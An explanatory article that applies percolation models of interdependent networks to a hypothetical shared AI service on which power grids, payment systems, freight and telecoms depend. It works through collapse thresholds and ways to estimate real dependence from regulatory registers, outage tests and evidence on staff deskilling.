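# Modeling a shared AI control layer as a hub network that power, finance, logistics and communications depend on

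## What is being modeled, and the basic theory of cascades between networks

Models of interdependent networks describe how a failure in one system spreads to others that depend on it. Physicists worked out the basic theory around 2010, using power grids and communication networks as their main example. The method treats each system as a set of nodes and links, removes some of the nodes, and computes how much of each system still works once the damage stops spreading. It can also describe a case that does not yet fully exist, in which power, finance, logistics and communications all rely on one artificial intelligence (AI) service. The AI layer is that service together with its data centers and software.

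Suppose four operators relied on the same AI layer. A grid operator would use it to forecast demand and wind and solar output, choose which power stations to run over the next few hours, and order switching at substations when a line came close to overload. A payment system would use it to score transfers for fraud and to release, hold or reroute them. A freight network would use it to match containers to trains and trucks and to replan after a delay. A telecom operator would use it to detect faults, route traffic and adjust the settings of radio masts. If the layer stopped, all four would lose part of their decision-making at the same time. The number of substations, clearing sites, terminals and exchanges that also stopped would depend on how much of the work staff and older software could take over.

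These sectors have long relied on computers. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2011), in *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks*, already pointed to the control systems that run power grids and the programs that manage the flow of railcars. A single system serving all of the sectors would be new. As of October 2026, nobody has documented a fully shared layer of this kind. Operators buy from many AI providers, and most treat the output as advice that a person or a conventional control program can overrule. The closest thing to a shared layer is probably the hosting. A few cloud companies run the data centers behind many of the competing services, so two operators with different AI suppliers may still depend on the same host.

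### Nodes, links and the giant component

A node is a unit that either works or does not, such as a substation, a payment-processing site, a freight terminal, a telephone exchange or, in the AI layer, a site that runs the AI models and answers requests. A connectivity link joins nodes of the same network, as a power line joins two substations. A dependency link joins nodes of different networks and means that one node stops working if the other stops. *Network Properties for Robust Multilayer Infrastructure Systems* (Mahabadi, Varga and Dolan, 2021) traces this distinction to the first papers that applied the theory to more than one network.

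The letter k stands for the average number of connectivity links per node. The simplest network with a given k is the random, or Erdős–Rényi, network, which one builds by placing links between nodes at random. Most nodes then have close to k links, and none has far more. Real grids do not grow this way, but researchers use random networks because they can solve them exactly. Of the 31 infrastructure studies that Mahabadi and colleagues reviewed, 25 used random networks and only two used real data.

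The initial failure removes a fraction 1 − p of the nodes and leaves a fraction p. Removing nodes cuts paths between the remaining ones, which may break the network into pieces. The largest piece is called the giant component if it still holds a sizable share of all the nodes. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) postulate in *Robustness of a Network of Networks* that only nodes in the giant component keep working.

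The postulate is reasonable for a substation with no generator nearby, because the substation has nothing to distribute once it loses its path to the main grid. It fits less well elsewhere. A town with its own power plant can sometimes run as an island, and a site that holds a complete copy of the AI model could keep answering local requests. In such cases the cascade model counts some working nodes as dead.

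### Why a single random network breaks up at 1/k

When a search of a random network follows a link from one node to a neighbor, that neighbor has on average k further links leading onward. If k is greater than 1, each step reaches more nodes than the last, and the search can spread through a fixed share of the whole network. If k is less than 1, the search dies out after a few steps because the network consists of small fragments. A giant component, meaning a connected piece that contains a fixed share of all nodes, therefore needs an average of more than one link per node. Percolation is the physicists' name for the study of when such components appear and vanish, and *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) builds its general solution on this branching argument.

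Now remove nodes at random. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, observe that what remains is again a random network, only thinner: each neighbor survives with probability p, so the average number of links falls from k to pk. The network breaks up when pk drops to 1, which gives the threshold

p_c = 1/k.

With k = 5 the threshold is 0.2, and random failures must destroy 80% of the nodes before the giant component disappears. (Cohen and colleagues use p for the fraction removed, so in their notation the same threshold reads 1 − 1/k.)

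A short equation gives the size of the giant component as well. Let P be the fraction of all the original nodes that belong to it. A node belongs if it survived the initial damage, which has probability p, and if at least one of its neighbors belongs. The number of such neighbors averages kP, and in a random network the chance of having none is e^(−kP). Hence

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

For k = 5, the working part is about 45% of the nodes at p = 0.5, 9% at p = 0.25, 2% at p = 0.21 and 0% at p = 0.2. Physicists call this smooth decline to zero a continuous or second-order transition. An operator would see such a network getting worse well before it failed completely.

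### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) introduced dependency into cascade models and was motivated by the 2003 blackout that hit much of Italy. Its model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes, and pairs each node in A with a random node in B. If either node in a pair fails, so does the other. A pair works only if its A-node is connected to the other working nodes in A through A's links, and its B-node is connected to the other working nodes in B through B's links.

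A toy system of two networks, A and B, illustrates the process. An attack removes one node of A, so its partner in B stops working and A splits into three pieces. Links in B between the partners of nodes in different pieces then fail, because the connection in A is gone, and B splits into four pieces. That split severs a link in A, which breaks into the same four pieces. The process stops there because the pieces of the two networks match, and only the largest matching piece still works. Science News' *When Networks Network* reports that a single attack leaves four of the original 12 nodes operating.

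In large random networks, the same back-and-forth can be calculated round by round. Because the two networks are wired independently, the nodes of B that have lost their partners are effectively a random sample of B, so the single-network formula applies again in each round with a smaller p. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) give the full recursion in the preprint version, which has the same title. If A is an AI layer and B a power grid, both random with k = 5 and fully dependent on each other, the recursion gives the following shares of working nodes after a random failure in the AI layer.

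| Round | Network that fragments | 40% of AI nodes fail (p = 0.60) | 55% of AI nodes fail (p = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI layer | 56.4% | 38.4% |
| 2 | Power grid | 52.3% | 29.7% |
| 3 | AI layer | 51.3% | 24.7% |
| 4 | Power grid | 51.1% | 20.4% |
| 5 | AI layer | 51.0% | 15.5% |
| 6 | Power grid | 51.0% | 8.1% |
| 7 | AI layer | 51.0% | 0% |

If 40% of the AI nodes fail, the cascade removes a few more percentage points and stops, but if 55% fail, it continues until the AI layer collapses. In round 1 the layer keeps 38% of its nodes, as it would if it stood alone. The grid then loses the partner of every missing AI node, along with other nodes that this disconnects, and these failures disable more AI nodes. The losses shrink each round until the fourth, then grow. By round 7, the damage to the AI layer is equivalent to a random failure that leaves 0.75 links per node, below the one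 link per node that a giant component needs, and the rest of the layer falls apart in a single step.

Close to the threshold, this lull can last much longer. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations of two networks with 128,000 nodes each, started just below the threshold. The working share stays nearly constant for many rounds, so the cascade can seem to have stopped. Chance differences in the damage determine whether a run then drops to zero or stabilizes.

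The location of the threshold follows from the same reasoning as before. A pair of nodes now needs a link into the working part in both networks, so the bracket appears twice:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

Write y for kP, the average number of working neighbors, and rearrange: pk = y/(1 − e^(−y))². The right-hand side is large when y is tiny and large again when y is big. In between it has a lowest value, 2.4554, at y = 1.2564. If pk is below 2.4554, no positive y satisfies the equation, and the only solution left is that nothing works. Hence, as Buldyrev and colleagues found,

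p_c = 2.4554/k,

and the share still working just above the threshold is 1.2564/k. Without the square, the right-hand side has no such dip. It falls steadily toward 1 as y shrinks to zero, which is why a lone network can fade away gradually and reaches its end at 1/k.

For k = 5, the threshold rises from 0.2 for a single network to 0.491 for the pair. The pair therefore collapses after losing about 51% of one network's nodes, whereas a single network could lose 80%. The collapse is also abrupt, or first-order. About 31% of the nodes still work at p = 0.50 and about a quarter just above p = 0.491, but none work just below it. In *The fragility of interdependency*, a commentary published alongside the 2010 paper, Vespignani considers this jump more important than the shift in the threshold because it makes a complete breakdown harder to anticipate or control.

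The threshold is perfectly sharp only in infinitely large networks. In a finite network, there is a range of values of p for which the network survives in some runs and collapses in others. Buldyrev and colleagues show that the width of this range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nodes. The range is negligible for networks of 100,000 nodes, but it would be about thirty times as wide for an AI layer with 100 serving sites, so a threshold quoted to three decimals would mean little.

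The choice of random networks also affects the results, because many real networks have a few nodes with an enormous number of links. On its own, such a network is very hard to break by random failure. Cohen and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of the Internet's nodes would have to fail. Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite effect in pairs of networks that depend on each other. In their simulations, with an average of four links per node, pairs with more unequal link counts collapsed after smaller losses, because a highly connected node in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. Mahabadi and colleagues report that pairing important nodes with each other reduces this weakness, and careful engineers might well do so. But for infrastructures with a few dominant nodes and haphazard dependencies, figures from random networks are likely to understate the risk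 of collapse.

### What the model gives, and the running example

The calculation yields a threshold, p_c, and the fraction of nodes that still work after any initial damage too small to cross it. An analyst can use these results to work out what follows if 55% of the AI nodes fail, but not how likely such a failure is in a given year. Finding the probability of collapse requires a separate estimate, from outage records or engineering judgment, of how often initial damage of each size occurs. The probability of collapse is then the probability that the damage exceeds 1 − p_c. The rounds in the model also do not correspond to minutes or hours. Vespignani calls the model "very stylized" because most real dependencies involve a flow of something across the network, so failure depends on more than which nodes are connected. For example, the model cannot represent an overloaded line that trips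 while every path is intact.

A fixed example shows how each further assumption changes the two numbers. It has five networks, one for the AI layer and one each for power, finance, logistics and communications. Each is a random network with k = 5, and all have the same number of nodes. The networks form a star with the AI layer at the center. Every node in the other four has a dependency link to one AI node and no dependency links to nodes of another infrastructure. Gao and colleagues (2011) simulated this layout with 100,000 nodes per network. They did not name the networks, so reading the central one as an AI layer is an extrapolation.

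In their version the dependency links run in both directions, and an AI site stops when its partner stops. This fits power and communications, because a data center needs both. It overstates how much AI sites depend on finance and logistics, since a server keeps running when a freight terminal closes. The starting values are the ones already computed. Each network alone would collapse when p fell to 0.2, and the AI layer paired with one infrastructure would collapse at 0.491. The second threshold rises with each infrastructure added.

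## Listing and classifying what depends on the AI layer

In the running example, every substation, clearing site, terminal and exchange stops when its partner in the AI layer stops. Few real sites depend on the AI layer this completely today, so a modeler needs to replace the assumption with measured values. Each infrastructure has a value q, the fraction of its nodes that cannot work without the AI layer, and a value s, the fraction of the AI layer's nodes that cannot work without that infrastructure. The example sets every q and s to 1. To find better values, the modeler lists the dependencies, works out what losing each one would do to a node, and adds up the results.

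### Physical, cyber, geographic and logical dependencies

Engineers usually sort a list of dependencies with a scheme from *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). That paper was written with the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's power crisis in mind. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) explains the scheme's four classes. A physical dependency involves a transfer of resources or equipment, such as electricity or fuel. A cyber dependency involves a transfer of data. A geographic dependency arises from location, as when one flood reaches two sites. A logical dependency is any other way the state of one infrastructure affects another, usually through human decisions, such as those about prices.

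An AI layer creates mostly cyber dependencies, because it delivers data such as forecasts, scores and instructions to grid operators, payment systems and other customers. The layer itself has a physical dependency on power and a cyber dependency on communications. It also needs data from its customers, such as current readings from the grid to produce a useful forecast of electricity demand.

The geographic class needs separate treatment because a data center and a substation on the same flood plain may fail together even though neither depends on the other. The model should count both as part of the initial damage, with no link between them.

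Logical dependencies are the easiest to overlook. For example, if an AI provider discovers that attackers have misused a model at one customer and withdraws it from all customers, the whole layer goes out of service even though no equipment has failed. Petit and Lewis complain that analysts file such mechanisms under "human factors" and rarely include them in their assessments. Omitting them here would miss a serious risk, because a single company's decision can remove the hub.

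The layer also affects the grid by drawing power from it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids, sent power companies a Level 3 alert listing essential actions on computational loads such as data centers. NERC (2026) warns that these loads could grow exponentially within four years and pose significant risks to the grid. This hazard is not a dependency in the model's sense, because a substation does not need a data center to work.

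### Turning an entry into a model element

To decide how to model a dependency, the modeler needs five facts besides its class: its direction, whether losing the service stops the node or only degrades it, whether staff or older software can take over, how long the loss takes to have an effect, and how many providers could supply the service.

The direction of a dependency matters, but studies rarely model it. Mahabadi and colleagues found directed links in only one of the 31 studies they reviewed. In many AI arrangements, dependence runs mainly one way. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, covers AI used with the computers that control physical equipment. It recommends that operators push data out of the control network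 and give the AI system no standing access to that network. Under that arrangement, an AI tool used by a power grid needs the grid's data, but the grid needs the tool only as far as staff act on its output.

The guidance also calls for a failsafe that returns each process to conventional automation or manual control. A modeler should check how many sites can use it at the same time, because ten engineers who can run any one substation by hand may be unable to run fifty at once.

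| If the AI layer stops, the node ... | Model element | Contribution to q |
|---|---|---|
| works as before | No link | 0 |
| works less well, and sometimes fails | Weaker link: the node stops with probability r | r |
| stops at once | Dependency link | 1 |
| stops after some hours or days | Dependency link with a delay | 0 for a shorter outage, 1 for a longer one |
| switches to a second provider with separate hosting | Link that acts only if both providers fail | 0 if only one provider fails |

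Summing over the classes of node then gives

q = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …,

where w is the share of the infrastructure's nodes in a class and r is the probability that a node of that class stops during an outage of the chosen length. The percolation literature can handle the result, since 14 of the 31 studies in the review by Mahabadi and colleagues included partial dependence.

A single q can still mislead, because dependence varies with conditions. Petit and Lewis list the state of operations among the dimensions an analyst must consider. Suppose a grid would lose 2% of its substations without AI on 350 days of the year and 40% on 15 days of extreme heat. The average loss is under 4%, which matches neither kind of day. Because collapse has a threshold, the modeler should run the calculation separately for ordinary and stressed days.

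### What AI does in the four infrastructures now

The power sector has the most detailed public record, and most of the AI uses recorded there are advisory. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools in use, one that forecasts how full the grid's batteries will be and one that forecasts the consumption of large customers that can cut their demand. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. A third tool, still in development at the time, would detect errors in market prices. Staff were using fixed rules for this, which had sometimes missed a problem for more than six months. If any of these tools stopped, ERCOT would have less information, but no substation would lose power as a direct result.

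Control-room assistants come next. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, offers utilities a tool called aLLarMa for testing. According to EPRI (2026), it answers questions in plain English and picks out critical alarms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a similar alarm tool that runs on an on-premise AI model. Such a tool belongs in the star only if it relies on an outside provider, because a model on the operator's own servers does not fail when that provider does.

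Other work is still experimental. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing decision support for grid operators in the laboratory's operations center, using a hybrid-cloud environment. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes grid projects among the 278 awards that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026, including AI models meant to cut studies of new data-center connections from months or years to minutes. Losing such a planning tool would delay construction but would not stop an existing node.

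CISA notes that some modern controllers run small predictive models that automatically balance loads or hold equipment in a safe state. Because these models run locally, they would normally have no link to a shared layer. In the same guidance, however, CISA warns that some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function, and an operator could own such a device without knowing it. CISA and its partners also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

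*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three quarters of UK financial firms already used AI. Firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses but full autonomy in only 2%, and they rated 16% of uses as highly material to the business. A third of the uses came from outside suppliers. The last four figures are shares of uses, so they can't be used as estimates of q, which is a share of nodes. A bank may have one highly material fraud filter that checks every payment it makes and twenty minor uses that affect no payments.

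Evidence for logistics and communications comes mostly from individual companies, so it shows that a use exists but gives little indication of how common it is. The US freight broker C.H. Robinson uses AI agents to quote prices and process orders that customers send by email. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom announced an agent, developed with Google Cloud, that monitors its mobile radio network for faults and can start correcting them.

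The last column of the table is a judgment about a one-day outage, based on the fallbacks that appear to exist.

| Infrastructure | Use of AI | Advisory or automatic | Fallback | Model element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Forecasts of battery charge and flexible load (ERCOT) | Advisory | Operators' judgment and other forecasts | No link; the tools run within ERCOT |
| Power | Sorting of control-room alarms (EPRI, Choi) | Advisory, partly in testing | Operators read the alarms themselves | No link on-premise; weaker link if a cloud service hosts it |
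| Power | Controllers with built-in predictive models (CISA) | Automatic | Conventional control | No link if self-contained; weaker or full dependency link if the device needs a vendor's cloud |
| Finance | Fraud scoring of payments | Automatic, with staff review of some cases | Fixed rules, more payments held | Weaker link |
| Logistics | Price quotes and order entry (C.H. Robinson) | Automatic for routine cases | Employees | Weaker link with a delay |
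| Communications | Fault detection in the radio network (Deutsche Telekom) | Partly automatic | Engineers and existing alarms | Weaker link |

No entry is a full dependency link without qualification. Setting q to 1 for any of these infrastructures would describe a possible future rather than current conditions.

### Where the data for q could come from

Finance has the best registers of these dependencies. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services and make it available to supervisors. For services that support critical functions, they record how heavily the function relies on the service, how easily they could replace the provider, and how quickly the function must recover. These entries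 closely match the facts needed for a model element. By combining registers, supervisors could see how many firms rely on one supplier.

The registers still have gaps. They cover only financial firms. The standard list of service types has no category for AI, so a fraud model may appear as cloud software or data analysis. Firms must trace only the subcontractors that underpin a service supporting a critical function. If a bank builds an AI model and runs it on its own machines, it has no supplier to record except perhaps the hardware maker.

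Under the United Kingdom's critical third parties regime, the Treasury designates providers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and financial regulators can then require them to report incidents and test their resilience. The regime covers Google Cloud, a possible hub, so regulators can question it directly, but only about its services to finance. Their remit does not include whether a telecom operator or a port relies on the same data centers.

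Electricity regulators have only begun to collect comparable information. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report twice a year on which types of AI they use and what they use them for, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Known uses in the state include facility inspections, outage modeling and customer service. The audit also covers gas and water, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel have petitioned for more detail, including information on each system, the level of human oversight and the outside vendors, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Tong said the extent of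 utilities' AI use is not public.

An inventory that included oversight and vendors would supply much of what a modeler needs, but not the fallback. CISA and its partners advise owners to list their AI components and the other components that rely on them. The second list is the one relevant to q. A common vocabulary may come from SAFERai.power, an initiative with more than 25 founding members, including NERC and several grid operators. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, it will set out levels of autonomy and tiers of use. If utilities reported in those terms, analysts could distinguish AI that advises from AI that controls automatically without reading every contract.

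**Suppliers' suppliers.** Contract lists can understate dependence on a shared host. Suppose 20% of freight terminals cannot work without AI vendor A, another 20% without vendor B and 10% without vendor C. If the list shows only these three vendors, it appears that no single failure can stop more than 20% of the terminals. But if A and B both rent their computing from one cloud company, that company's q is 40%. The modeler therefore has to ask each vendor where it runs its models and treat the deepest supplier they share as the hub. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask their equipment vendors the same question, though outages sometimes reveal the shared supplier first.

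### Switching the service off

In a switch-off test, the operator disables the AI service at a sample of sites for long enough that a dependent site would stop, then counts the sites that do. This is the only method in the list that measures r directly, whereas surveys collect managers' predictions.

In a small sample, however, finding no failures does not show that r is zero. If 14% of all sites would stop, about 5% of random samples of 20 would still show no failures. A test in which all 20 sites keep working therefore rules out, at the usual 95% level, only shares above roughly 14%. With 60 sites and no failures, the limit drops to about 5%.

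The test also has to resemble the modeled outage. An operator that tests one site at a time can send its best people there, but in a general outage every site would need them. A test on a mild spring day gives little guidance for a heat wave. Operators have good reasons to avoid a full-scale test under stress, so the most important value of r will usually be an extrapolation. Simulators can reduce the extrapolation needed for control-room staff, since a trainer can remove the AI tools during a simulated storm without putting customers at risk.

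### From list to range: a grid with 1,000 substations

This example uses a regional grid with 1,000 substations and a one-day outage of the shared AI layer on a day of high demand. All the numbers below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method. In the low column, fallbacks work nearly everywhere, and in the high column, many fail.

| Use of AI | Substations it serves | Stop, low case | Stop, high case |
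|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of maintenance | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud-based forecasts and alarm sorting in the control room | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Controllers that need a vendor's cloud | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Automatic switching by a cloud AI service | 150 | 15 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **130** |
| **q** | | **0.015** | **0.13** |

Maintenance scheduling is used at 600 substations but adds none to the total, because equipment does not wear out in a day. The control-room tools are used for all 1,000 substations, and losing them does not directly stop any. In the high case, however, operators without the tools miss an overload and 50 substations lose supply. For automatic switching, older software or crews take over at 90% of the sites in the low case and 60% in the high case. The total assumes that no substation appears in two rows.

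The row for automatic switching by a cloud service is hypothetical. Leaving it out is closer to the documented position and gives a range of 0 to 0.07. Counting every substation that AI serves in some way would have given q = 1.

Most of the width of the estimate's range comes from uncertainty about fallbacks, since the number of AI installations is the same in both columns. A utility would improve the estimate more by testing the 150 automatic sites than by making a complete inventory of its software licenses.

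The control-room row also shows a weakness of the method. Either the operators cope and no substation stops, or they miss something important and far more than 50 stop. The figure of 50 is a compromise between these outcomes. Because q spreads the loss evenly, it treats one shared event as many independent ones. A more careful analyst would run the model once with this row at zero and once with a large block of substations removed, and report both results.

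### Estimating s

The same procedure, applied to what the AI layer depends on, gives s. The layer's nodes are data centers, which all need electricity, so s for power is close to 1 for any outage that outlasts their batteries and generators. A site without connectivity may keep running but cannot answer remote customers, so s for communications is also close to 1, except for sites with several independent carriers. For finance and logistics, s is close to 0 over a day, although a long freight failure could eventually deprive data centers of generator fuel or spare parts.

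The dependency between power and the AI layer is markedly asymmetric. The hypothetical grid has a q of at most 0.13, while nearly every AI site depends on electricity. The running example hides this difference because it treats dependency links as mutual. To place the links, a modeler also needs to know which substation feeds which data center. NERC's alert covers the modeling, study and monitoring of computational loads, so grid operators that follow it should collect much of that information.

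### How q can rise without a new contract

Manual control works as a fallback only as long as staff can still run the system by hand. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills needed in an outage. The warning is plausible, but CISA and its partners give no data on how quickly control room staff lose these skills.

Some evidence comes from aviation, where Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Their ability to read instruments and handle the aircraft had mostly survived years of automation, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Control-room work consists largely of tasks like these.

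*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before the introduction and in 22% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the decline. Still, it suggests that doctors' skills may decline within months of AI's introduction.

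In the low case above for the grid, staff and older software take over at 90% of the 150 automatic sites, and 15 sites stop. If retirements and lack of practice halved that coverage to 45% over five years, about 82 sites would stop and q would rise from 0.015 to 0.082. The utility's entries in any register would stay the same, because it would have signed and installed nothing new.

The grid itself may also adapt to the AI layer, so staff skill is only part of the problem. ERCOT limits the number of scenarios it studies in real time because the calculations take too long, and it expects that machine learning could let it study more. If operators used those extra studies to run lines closer to their limits, the older, slower method would no longer be an adequate substitute, even if staff remembered it well. Regulation can also change q. ERCOT lists the limits that NERC's security standards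 place on its use of cloud services as a barrier to machine learning, and suggests that the definitions in those standards may need revision. A revision would make it easier to move tools from ERCOT's own servers to a shared host.

An estimate of q therefore needs a date and a schedule for repeating it. CISA and its partners observe that keeping people in the decision loop also keeps them trained, and regular manual drills would do the same. A drill with the AI switched off also gives a new value of r if the operator records which sites failed.

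## Computing the collapse threshold when several infrastructures depend on one hub

The estimates of q for today's infrastructures all fall well below 1. The calculation still begins with q = s = 1, because that case has an exact solution. It also gives an upper bound on the running example's threshold when failures are random and dependencies pair nodes one to one, because partly dependent networks are more robust than fully dependent ones (Gao et al., 2010).

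### Five networks that all need each other

Under full dependence, each AI site has one partner in each of the four infrastructures. These five nodes can be pictured as a column: an AI site, a substation, a clearing site, a freight terminal and a telephone exchange. If one of them stops, the other four stop too. Let n be the number of networks, including the AI layer, and let P be the share of columns that still work when the cascade ends. For random networks with the same k, Gao and colleagues (2011) give

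P = p(1 − e^(−kP))ⁿ.

As in the formulas for one and two networks, p is the chance of surviving the initial damage, and the bracket is the chance that a node is linked to the working part of its network. The bracket now appears n times, once for each node in the column. We can multiply these chances only because the model wires each network independently of the others, so a poorly connected substation is no more likely than any other to have a poorly connected terminal as its partner.

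Plotting the right-hand side against P, together with the diagonal where both sides are equal, shows the threshold. With two or more networks, the curve is S-shaped. It starts flat because, when few columns work, a column is very unlikely to have working neighbors in every network. It then climbs steeply and levels off near p. If p is large, the curve crosses the diagonal at two points above zero, and the cascade stops at the upper one. Reducing p lowers the whole curve until, at the threshold, it only touches the diagonal. Below the threshold, the two meet only at P = 0, so nothing works.

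At the touching point the curve and the diagonal have the same height and the same slope. With y = kP, the two conditions combine into

e^y = 1 + ny.

The solution y gives both the threshold, p_c = y/(k(1 − e^(−y))ⁿ), and the share still working just above it, y/k. For n = 5 the solution is y = 2.660, so p_c = 3.822/k, or 0.764 with k = 5. The table lists the results for one to five networks.

| Networks (n) | p_c at k = 5 | Share of AI nodes whose loss causes collapse | Share working just above p_c | Smallest k that can hold together |
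|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI layer alone) | 0.200 | 80% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 51% | 25% | 2.46 |
| 3 | 0.618 | 38% | 38% | 3.09 |
| 4 | 0.702 | 30% | 47% | 3.51 |
| 5 (running example) | 0.764 | 24% | 53% | 3.82 |

The first infrastructure to join raises the threshold by 0.29 and the fourth by only 0.06, but the drop at the threshold keeps growing with each one added. In the running example, each network has 96% of its nodes working with no damage, 76% at p = 0.85, 67% at p = 0.80, 58% at p = 0.77 and none at p = 0.76. The loss of a few more AI sites therefore brings down all five networks while more than half of every infrastructure is still running.

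Gao and colleagues checked the formula by simulating five networks of 100,000 nodes each with k = 5. At p = 0.85, the average of 40 runs settled at the predicted share. They also plotted 50 individual runs at p = 0.755, just below the predicted threshold of 0.76449, against the theoretical course of the cascade. In star arrangements with a million nodes per network, the number of rounds before the damage stopped rose sharply near the threshold, so simulations can use that rise to locate it. Because these simulations use the same random wiring and one-to-one pairing as the formula, they confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about real infrastructure.

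The damage can also start outside the AI layer. Under full dependence, randomly losing 24% of the substations has the same effect as losing 24% of the AI sites, because either disables 24% of the columns. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2013), in *Robustness of network of networks under targeted attack*, remove a fraction 1 − p of the nodes from every network at once. For random failures this replaces p with pⁿ, so in the running example, losing about 5% of the nodes in each of the five networks is enough for collapse. Someone watching only one network would consider that loss minor. The paper also lets better-connected nodes fail more often, as they might under a deliberate attack, and finds that the threshold rises further.

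### A star, a line and a tree end the same way

The formula includes the number of networks but not how they are connected. Gao and colleagues simulated five networks arranged as a star, a line and a tree. The cascades took different courses but ended with the same share of working nodes.

Their recursion shows how differently a cascade can unfold in a star and in a line. Suppose 15% of the AI sites fail. In a star with the AI layer at the center, 83.7% of the layer's sites are working in round 1, 78.0% in round 3 and 76.5% in round 5, because damage comes back from all four infrastructures at the same time. If the five networks form a line with the AI layer at one end, the shares in those rounds are 83.7%, 82.2% and 80.6%, and the network at the far end loses its first nodes only in round 5. Both cascades stop with 75.8% of the layer's sites working.

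This is because a column works only if all five of its members are connected in their own networks, and if any member fails, the whole column fails. The dependency links inside the column determine the path the failure takes and therefore how long it takes to spread. *Mutually connected component of network of networks with replica nodes* (2014) proves that rearranging the dependency links inside each column doesn't change which columns survive, as long as each column stays in one piece. The proof also covers arrangements with loops, provided the links never leave the column.

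That proviso matters because, if the links around a loop lead from a node to a different random node in the same network, one failure can travel along a chain through much of the system. Gao and colleagues (2010) show that in such a loop even a vanishingly small initial failure destroys the whole system. *Percolation in networks of networks with random matching of nodes* (2014) drops the columns and lets each dependency link end at a random node, and networks with more partners then have different thresholds from those with fewer.

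For fully dependent infrastructures with orderly pairing, a system with the shared AI layer as its hub can therefore absorb as much damage as a chain in which finance needs power, power needs communications and so on. The cascade spreads faster with a hub, which could matter to operators who need time to react.

### Nodes with a single link

Part of the fragility comes from the choice of random networks. With k = 5, about 4% of the nodes in such a network have one link or none, and a node with one link is cut off if its only neighbor fails. Because a column is only as well connected as its least connected node, these nodes weaken about 19% of columns of five and would weaken 41% of columns of thirteen. With thirteen networks, an AI layer and twelve fully dependent infrastructures, the threshold for k = 5 exceeds 1, so the system cannot hold together even when undamaged.

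Gao and colleagues compared this with regular networks, in which every node has exactly k links. Five fully dependent regular networks with k = 5 collapse at p = 0.605, so they can lose about 40% of one network's nodes instead of 24%. For any k above 2, a system of regular networks survives small damage however many networks it contains, because no node has only one link. The transition is still abrupt. A modeler with real data should therefore count the nodes with one link before considering the average number of links. Adding a second link to each of those nodes may help more than adding many links between nodes that already have several.

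The same paper deals with networks of unequal k. Networks far better connected than the rest add almost nothing to the cascade, so one can leave them out of n. This probably applies to an AI layer, because its sites reach each other over many routes, and a site with a complete copy of the model may not need the other sites at all. In either case the AI layer's bracket is close to 1, four brackets remain, and the threshold in the running example falls from 0.76 to 0.70.

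### Partial dependence, where the center matters

Once q and s drop below 1, the columns no longer fail as units, and the arrangement of the networks affects the result. Gao and colleagues state this contrast in the published version of their 2010 paper. *Percolation of a general network of networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2013) gives the general equations, which use a separate fraction for each direction of dependence and include the star as a special case.

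Let m be the number of infrastructures, all with the same q and s. Let A be the working share of the AI layer and B that of each infrastructure, and abbreviate a = 1 − e^(−kA) and b = 1 − e^(−kB). If the initial damage hits only the AI layer, then

A = p · a · (1 − s + s·b)^m

B = b · (1 − q + q · p · a · (1 − s + s·b)^(m−1)).

In the first line, an AI site works if it survived the initial damage (p), has a link to working AI sites (a), and, for each of the m infrastructures, either does not need that infrastructure (1 − s) or has a partner there that is still connected (s·b). The second line gives the conditions for a node in one of those infrastructures. A substation, for example, works if it has a link to the working grid (b) and either does not need the AI layer (1 − q) or has an AI partner that is working.

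The exponent in the second line is m − 1 so that the substation's own state is not counted twice. This relies on the no-feedback condition, which requires that if the substation's AI partner depends on a substation, it depends on that same one. With q = s = 1, both lines reduce to the formula for full dependence.

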